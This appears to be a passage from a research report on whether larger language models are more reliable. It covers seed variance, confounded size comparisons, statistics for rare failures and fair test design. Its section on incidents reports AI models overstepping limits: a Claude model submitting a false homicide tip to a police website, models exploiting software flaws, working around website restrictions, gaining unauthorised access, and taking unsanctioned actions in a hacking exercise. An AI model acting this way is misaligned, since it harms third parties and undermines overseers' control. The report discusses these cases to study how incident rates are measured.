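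The result assumes that errors add up and that later steps never undo them. Real models sometimes correct their own mistakes, and an outside checker can also correct them. Majumdar shows that a perfect checker that repairs errors during generation slows the decline, and argues that this works best where errors show up locally, as in code. A program that checks each switching command before the next one is issued would be similar, if it can detect dangerous commands.

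The theory also predicts when more parameters help. A model's average prediction error is modeled as the larger of two terms, one that falls with model size and one that falls with the amount of training data, plus the uncertainty that remains once the input is known. If the size term is 0.3 and the data term is 0.2, a larger model can reduce the error by 0.1, after which only more data will help. To derive the exact rates at which the terms fall, Majumdar assumes that the statistical patterns shared across training tasks follow power laws. He illustrates the theory with public benchmarks but does not train models of different sizes to test the predicted rates.

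### Identical models from different random seeds

Most size series contain one training run per size, so a difference between two models in a series could be partly due to chance. A number called the seed determines the random weights that training starts from and the random order of the texts. Researchers can measure the effect of chance by repeating the training with new seeds and changing nothing else.

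van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did this for five sizes of the open Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each. Average accuracy barely depended on the seed in 48 of the 50 runs. The other two suffered sudden jumps in training error and ended with lower accuracy. Both were at the largest size. Two runs picked at random would both belong to that size only about 4% of the time, but two failures are too few to establish that larger models train less stably.

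Individual answers varied much more than the averages. The researchers measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (a − c)/(1 − c)

where a is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance. It settled at about 0.5. If the models spread their answers evenly over four options, c is 0.25 and a is 0.625, so two models with the same design, data and average accuracy would give different answers to three questions in eight. These models are far smaller than any that an operator would use. But Hägele and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bui, Savova and Wang on fine-tuning, in which models with identical accuracy could disagree on 70% of individual predictions because of the seed alone.

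Greater size seems to reduce this kind of variation. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. These probabilities diverged early in training, and only those of the larger models later became more alike again.

Chance can decide whether a model learns a skill. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. Training only one model per size could therefore show a sudden jump, or even a decline, when the chance of success actually rises smoothly.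 *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similar random jumps during the training of Pythia models and traced them to the moment when a model learns which earlier words to attend to.

Zhao and colleagues saw the same split in a released model. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 0.5B to random values 80 times, each time retraining the model on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, some of the 80 models never learned to give a valid answer, while others scored at chance or better. All 80 versions of the 1.5B model scored around chance or better. However, the larger model went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice, so size may not explain the whole difference.

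Larger models are rarely trained more than once because each run is so expensive. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters from three random seeds, and the scores on a grammar test differed by 1.6 percentage points. The study tested whether an extra stage of training helps, and the estimated effect on the grammar score ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, depending on the seed. The effects on broader groups of tasks had the same direction in all three runs. When models of different sizes from the same family have each been trained only once, a gap of a point or two on a single test is therefore weak evidence that size made the difference.

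## What comparisons of model size can and cannot show

An operator choosing between two products only needs to know which one fails less in its own work. If the larger one does better in a fair trial, the operator can buy it without knowing why. The reason matters when someone uses the result to predict how an untested model will perform, such as next year's release or another size of the same model. That prediction is sound only if size itself made the difference, and in most published comparisons several other things differed along with size.

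### Training text and imitation of larger models

Google trained the larger Gemma 3 models on more text than the smaller ones. Its technical report on the family gives the amounts.

| Gemma 3 model | Training text (tokens) |
|---|---|
| 1B | 2 trillion |
| 4B | 4 trillion |
| 12B | 12 trillion |
| 27B | 14 trillion |

The 12B model has twelve times as many parameters as the 1B model and was trained on six times as much text. In Xin's box puzzles, the share of answers that followed an altered step rose from 26.7% with the smaller model to 98.4% with the larger one. The extra text may explain part of that rise. Meta's original LLaMA models, which were among those in the *Nature* study of abstention, also differ in both size and training text, but the difference in text is smaller. Meta trained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion.

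Using equal amounts of text doesn't fully solve this, because smaller models then get more text per parameter. Alibaba trained all its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which is 60,000 tokens per parameter for the 0.6B model and about 1,100 for the 32B model. A researcher could instead keep the ratio of tokens to parameters constant, but the comparison would then show the combined effect of extra parameters and extra text, rather than the effect of extra parameters alone.

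Many small models are also trained by distillation, in which they learn to imitate a larger model's output. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by removing parameters from Llama 3.1 8B, then trained them to match the token probabilities of the 8B and 70B models. A distilled model usually does better than a model of the same size trained on text alone, so a series whose smallest models are distilled probably understates the effect of size. Xin's Llama series combines these two distilled models with the 8B model, which Meta trained from scratch.

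### A change of post-training inside the Qwen3 family

Alibaba changed its post-training method between the 14B and 32B Qwen3 models, which affects more than the tests with invented concepts. Improvement also stalled or reversed between these two sizes in Faghih and colleagues' rewording tests, Dong and colleagues' instruction tests, and Chakrabarti's study of long responses.

Two explanations fit these results equally well: size stops helping at about 14 billion parameters, or the change in training caused the stall. The change in training doesn't cause a stall on every task, however, since Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the 32B model's answers agreed with one another more often than the 14B model's did on all four of their tasks.

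The Qwen team's technical report shows how much the training method can matter when model size is constant. Reinforcement learning raised an 8B model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems to 67.6%. Training the same starting model to imitate a larger model instead raised the score to 74.4% and took about a tenth of the computing time.

Figures from the leading American developers show similar effects in closed models. These figures use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that this loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, their later training is the most likely reason.

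According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports a wider gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which scored 127 and 149 with roughly equal losses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

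The tests behind these scores used different settings, and two models with the same loss can have different numbers of parameters. The index measures capability, so it is only indirect evidence about reliability. Even so, models that predicted text about equally well differed by 22 points, which is a strong reason not to attribute every difference between two products to size.

### One name for several base models

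DeepSeek's R1 family is the clearest example of different models sharing a name. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek also released six much smaller models under the same name, which it made by training other companies' models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The table shows the model each one started from and its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, as DeepSeek reported them.

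| DeepSeek-R1 distilled model | Starting model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 28.9% |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 55.5% |
| 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4% |
| 14B | Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% |
| 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 72.6% |
| 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 70.0% |

The score falls from 7B to 8B and again from 32B to 70B, and at both points the starting model changes from Qwen to Llama. The score rises with every increase in size among the four models that started from Qwen, and also between the two that started from Llama.

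Even the four Qwen-based models differ in more than size. The two smallest started from a version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, and the two larger ones from the general version. In the *Safety4DM* tests on drivers' questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 47% at 7 billion parameters and over 90% at 14 billion. Part of that increase may have come from replacing a mathematics model with a general one, so a minimum size based on these scores could easily be too high.

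### Compression, reasoning length and active parameters

Researchers can also introduce differences when they run the models. Rai and colleagues report that Llama 2 70B takes up 138 gigabytes and Llama 2 7B takes up 13.5, while the graphics card they used holds 80. A group with one such card can run the small model as released but has to compress the large one, for example by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, which would reduce it to about 35 gigabytes. Rai and colleagues compressed all three of their models the same way. In the *Nature* study, only the largest tuned BLOOM model was compressed, so any harm from compression would have looked like an effect of size.

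The bias can also go the other way. In the IBM study of repeated answers, Qwen2.5 7B ran through Ollama, whose standard downloads are usually compressed to about 4 bits, while the larger models ran on a cloud service. The small model may therefore have differed from the others in compression as well as size and server, though compression doesn't necessarily make a model's answers less repeatable.

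Reasoning length is harder to equalise, because a larger model may write more before it answers. In the power-system questions of *PS-HalluBench*, Qwen3.5 27B typically took more than 13 times as long over a calculation as Qwen3.5 9B. The larger model has only three times as many parameters, so each token should take roughly three times as long on similar hardware. Either the hardware differed or the larger model also reasoned at much greater length. If it did reason at greater length, some of its 15.5-point lead may have come from the extra reasoning. Giving both models the same output limit would not reliably separate the effect of size from that of reasoning length, since a low limit cuts off the model that writes more.

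For mixture-of-experts models, the result of a size comparison can depend on whether total or active parameters are counted. Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick both have 17 billion active parameters, but Maverick has many more experts and so a much larger total. Comparing the two can show the effect of adding experts, but not the effect of using more computation per token.

Rai and colleagues found few open model families without these problems. They rejected Llama 3 and 3.1 because only two sizes would run on their card, and Llama 3.2 because it has only two text-only sizes. Phi-3 stops at 14 billion parameters, and Qwen's developers document their training data less openly. OPT and Pythia offer well-controlled series, but both are older than Llama 2 and less like the models that companies now use. Rai and colleagues chose Llama 2, whose three sizes Meta trained on the same 2 trillion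 tokens, though the 70B model has a slightly different attention mechanism from the other two.

Researchers face a trade-off between isolating the effect of size and studying current models. The model series that best isolate size consist of old or very small models. The models a control room might buy also differ in other ways, and outsiders can identify only some of those differences.

### How pooling families can hide an effect of size

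Surveys of dozens of models often correlate size with performance across all of them. The result can be misleading even when every model family shows the same trend. In one invented example, an older family fails 40% of its tasks at 7 billion parameters and 30% at 70 billion, while a newer family fails 15% at 4 billion and 10% at 30 billion.

| Model | Failure rate | Rank by size | Rank by failure rate | Difference squared |
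|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer, 4B | 15% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Older, 7B | 40% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Newer, 30B | 10% | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Older, 70B | 30% | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation for n models is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0. Within each family, the larger model always fails less and the correlation is −1.

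The correlation disappears because most of the comparisons are between families. Four models make six pairs, and only two of those pairs are models from the same family. In three of the other four pairs, the larger model belongs to the older family and fails more. *PilotBench* contains a real example of such a pair in its flight forecasts, where Qwen3 32B had a lower average error than the older and much larger Qwen2.5 72B.

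Pooling model families can also make size appear to matter when it doesn't. If an older family fails 40% of its tasks at both 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a newer one fails 10% at both 30 and 70 billion, size makes no difference within either family. But the rank correlation between size and failure rate across all four models is −0.89, because the newer models are also larger.

Statisticians can avoid both errors by giving each family its own baseline:

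failure rate = baseline of the family + b × log₁₀(size)

In the first example, a tenfold increase in size lowers the failure rate by 10 percentage points in the older family and by about 5.7 in the newer one. Fitting both families together gives an estimate for b of about −8 points. In the second example, b is 0. The method compares models only within the same family, so differences between developers and generations do not affect the estimate, but other differences between models in a family still can. A survey that includes only one model from each family provides no information about b.

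### Release date and the shrinking meaning of size

A family's baseline depends heavily on when its developer trained it, and this dependence seems to have grown. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the evaluation group METR, analyses OpenAI's measurements of how well 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed set of the company's own code. Until early 2026 the loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year, and after February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year. At the later rate, two models released six months apart would differ in loss by as much as two models released three and a half years apart at the earlier rate.

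The figures cover a single company, and larger models may have caused part of the fall. According to Radar Digital, measures of capability did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree about why. The post's analysis therefore gives a reason to record release dates precisely, but it does not provide a formula for correcting them.

Algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says this progress is why most Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts models and benchmarks on a common scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Estimates vary widely, however. A LessWrong forum post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests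 a rate ten times as high, although one commenter considers it an overestimate.

A rough calculation shows what the lower figure could mean for size. Training a dense model takes about

C = 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If the amount of text stays the same and the required computing power falls sixfold in a year, so does the required number of parameters. A model of about 12 billion parameters could then match last year's model of 70 billion. If developers instead reduce text and parameters in proportion, each falls by the square root of six, and the equivalent model has about 29 billion parameters. After two years, the two assumptions give 2 billion and 12 billion.

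These figures are for general capability, and reliability may not improve with it. Small models also have less room to store facts, so better training may improve their reasoning more than their knowledge of rare equipment faults. But the calculation shows why "at least 30 billion parameters" would be a poor long-term purchasing rule.

Adjusting for release date with a single number may not work either. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes improvements that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In its invented example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Distillation has the opposite effect because it mainly benefits small models. The gap between small and large models in the same family can therefore widen or narrow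 from one generation to the next, and a gap measured with Llama 2 in 2023 may not apply to a family released in 2026.

### Product rank as a substitute for size

When a closed model's parameter count is unpublished, researchers need another measure of size. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) used a model's rank within its product line, with the smallest model ranked 0, the next 1 and so on. Their statistical model had a separate baseline for each line, which avoids the error of pooling different lines.

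The study measured something close to run-to-run consistency. Fifteen models played 100 invented characters and rated 30 statements or considerations about morality from 0 to 5, answering each question ten times per character at a temperature of 0.1. The moral robustness score is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of the repeated ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 108, so its ratings typically varied by less than 0.01 points. DeepSeek V3 and two Grok models scored about 3.3, so theirs varied by about 0.3 points.

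Model family accounted for 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), and Costa and colleagues report no effect of size. They conclude that post-training mainly determines robustness. That is plausible, but families also differ in pretraining, architecture and servers, and the study cannot separate these causes. It does show that a buyer would learn much more about this kind of consistency from the developer's name than from the product tier.

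The researchers also measured susceptibility, or how much the ratings changed from one character to another. It rose by 0.056 points for each step up in rank, with a standard error of 0.035. A slope at least this far from zero would appear by chance about 15% of the time. Model family accounted for 54% of the variation, but dividing the 15 models into six families at random would account for about 36% on average.

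Rank has real advantages as a measure of size. It requires no secret information, and it compares products from the same developer. Its weakness is that the steps mean different things, as some of the study's seven product lines show:

- GPT-4.1 has three tiers (nano, mini and the full model), and moving up a tier counts as one step regardless of how many parameters it adds.
- The step from Llama 4 Scout to Maverick increases total parameters but not active ones.
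- The step from DeepSeek V3 to V3.1 is a change of version, as the researchers acknowledge. The two have the same number of parameters.

Six of the seven lines contain only two models, so a single mislabelled step can considerably affect the result. A study using ranks could reduce this problem by excluding version changes and repeating the analysis with each line left out in turn. Even then, it could only support a conclusion about moving up a product tier.

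Training computation is no better as a substitute for parameter count. By the formula above, 10²⁶ operations would train a dense model of about 460 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens, or one of about 930 billion on 18 trillion. Anthropic's total also includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so only part of it can be used to estimate parameter count. In a reply to that post, another forum user tried to guess which Claude models fall below the limit, but such guesses are too uncertain to use as the axis of a graph.

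### How many trials a rare failure requires

All these problems concern what researchers compare. Another is how many runs they need, and for the failures that matter most in safety-critical work the numbers are large. The limit of about 3/n on the failure rate after n clean trials comes from a short calculation. If a model fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

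(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

Such a record is also weaker evidence of future reliability than it seems. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without failure. Someone who starts out considering every failure rate equally likely, and then sees 300 clean trials, should put the chance that the next 300 are also clean at about 50%. Under another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high failure rates, the chance is about 71%. Because the starting assumption matters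 so much, the paper calculates a range of results from many different ones.

Comparing two models takes more trials than testing one. To distinguish failure rates p₁ and p₂ with an 80% chance of success, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

trials per model. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, this is 7.85 × 0.014875/0.000025, or about 4,700. For rates ten times lower, it is about 47,000. A study with a few hundred runs per model could easily miss the fact that one model fails twice as often as the other.

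*AeroCopilotBench* tested each model in 219 runs of cockpit emergencies, enough to detect a large difference between models but not a small one. DeepSeek-V4 Flash broke a safety rule in 31 runs and Pro in 7, a difference of about four standard errors. Qwen3.5 122B did so in 44 runs and the 397B model in 35, a difference of only about 1.1 standard errors, which could well be chance.

All these calculations assume independent trials. Repeated runs of one task are rarely independent, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. If r is the correlation between runs of the same task and m is the number of runs per task, the total number of runs has to be divided by

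1 + (m − 1) × r

to get the equivalent number of independent trials. With a correlation of 0.5, 300 runs spread over 100 tasks are worth 150 independent trials, and 300 runs of 30 tasks are worth only about 55. In the second case, a clean record would still be compatible with a failure rate of more than 5%. If a model gives exactly the same answer every time, repeating one question 300 times is worth a single trial.

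Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that tasks are independent when each one starts in a fresh session. They exclude agents that keep a memory or whose actions affect later tasks. A model that monitors a power grid for a week is one of these excluded agents, so researchers would have to count the whole week as one trial.

### Incidents without a count of runs

Companies run their models far more often than any researcher could, so reports of real incidents might help overcome the limits of these numbers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude models had exploited software flaws, submitted sensitive forms and worked around restrictions on real websites. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact.

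In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the lowest tier, was given the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

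One incident does not show that small models are more likely to do such things. The published accounts do not give the number of such tasks Haiku performed, and one incident in a thousand tasks would be a far higher rate than one in ten million. They also omit how often larger Claude models did the same job. If a larger model had done it 10,000 times without an incident, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000.

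Commercial usage figures can't fill the gap. Willison (2026) lists estimates of companies' spending on Anthropic models in July 2026, based on billing data from customers of the payment firm Ramp. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% and Haiku 4.5 for 1.0%. Spending understates the use of cheap models, and the billing data don't cover Anthropic's internal tests, where the false tip came from.

Even when the number of runs is known, it may be the wrong denominator for an incident rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. It later found a fourth, then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. The rate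 is 1 in 47,000 for the first search and 1 in 120 million for the wider one, but most of the additional transcripts probably offered no opportunity for such an incident. A useful rate has to count opportunities, and large models may get more opportunities because companies give them harder tasks and wider access.

Capability also limits which incidents are possible. A model that cannot find a software flaw will never exploit one, even if its judgment is poor. A smaller model could therefore have fewer incidents because it can do less, just as a weak agent can have a high consistency score.

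A controlled test produces much better evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise. The UK AI Security Institute had given the model internet access and removed the usual cyber safeguards. The rate was 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35%, for one model under one set of conditions. If a smaller model from the same family took such actions in 4 of 43 runs of the same exercise, the difference could still be due to chance.

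Incident reports are most useful as a source of test cases. The false tip shows that a model can treat a form on a police website as a harmless exercise. Researchers could build a copy of such a site and count how often models of each size submit the form.

### Designing a fair test

Ideally, a test of whether size itself improves reliability would compare models that differ only in size. A developer could train models of three sizes on the same text, make two versions of each with different kinds of post-training, and test all six on the same tasks. Comparing sizes within each kind of post-training would isolate the effect of size, and comparing the two kinds at each size would show whether post-training can substitute for size. The developer would also need to train at least one of the six several times with different random seeds, to show how much the seed affects the results.

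Outsiders cannot vary size alone in released models, but they can compare models of different sizes from the same family and generation, and state what is known about their training. They should report total and active parameters, run every model at the same numerical precision on the same server software, and test several reasoning budgets. Plotting failures against reasoning length for each model would show whether the larger one still does better when both reason at the same length.

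The choice of tasks can decide the result of a comparison. For example, if a small model were better at routine work and a large one were better in emergencies, the result would depend on how much of each the test included. Software engineers use the term "operational profile" for how often each kind of task occurs in practice, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that any statement about reliability depends on it.

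| Model | Fails routine tasks | Fails emergencies | Overall, if 1% of tasks are emergencies | Overall, if 10% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1% | 30% | 0.40% | 3.09% |
| Large | 0.5% | 10% | 0.60% | 1.45% |

The small model has the lower overall failure rate at a quiet site, but the large model has the lower rate at a busy one. Researchers should therefore test many more emergencies than would occur naturally and report the failure rate for each kind of task, so that operators can weight these rates by how often each kind occurs at their own site.

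Every model should attempt the same tasks because this makes the comparison more efficient. Miller recommends such paired comparisons, along with error margins that account for related questions, in a report for Anthropic that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues review. If the larger model fails only on tasks that the smaller one also fails, pairing reduces the number of tasks needed to distinguish failure rates of 1% and 0.5% from about 4,700 to 1,600. If the two models' failures are unrelated, pairing saves almost no tasks.

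For a fixed number of runs, testing more tasks gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate than repeating the same ones, but measuring consistency requires some repetition. Three runs per task would be a reasonable compromise. Testers should vary the runs by rewording the request and introducing faults in the tools, and should have the model state its confidence before it learns the outcome. Graders should not know which model they are assessing, and an automatic grader should not come from the developer of any model in the test.

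Comparisons of model size should report accuracy, repeated success and severe failures separately. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and propose a hard constraint against any decline in safety, so that gains elsewhere cannot compensate for it. The results should therefore include the number of severe failures for each model and the number of opportunities for them, even when both counts are too small to establish a difference.

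The main part of the test would take 84,600 runs, with each of the 4,700 tasks run three times for each of six combinations of size and training. Few university groups could afford that many long simulations with large models. It would be a modest addition for a leading developer, since Anthropic searched more than 5,000 times as many transcripts for security incidents.
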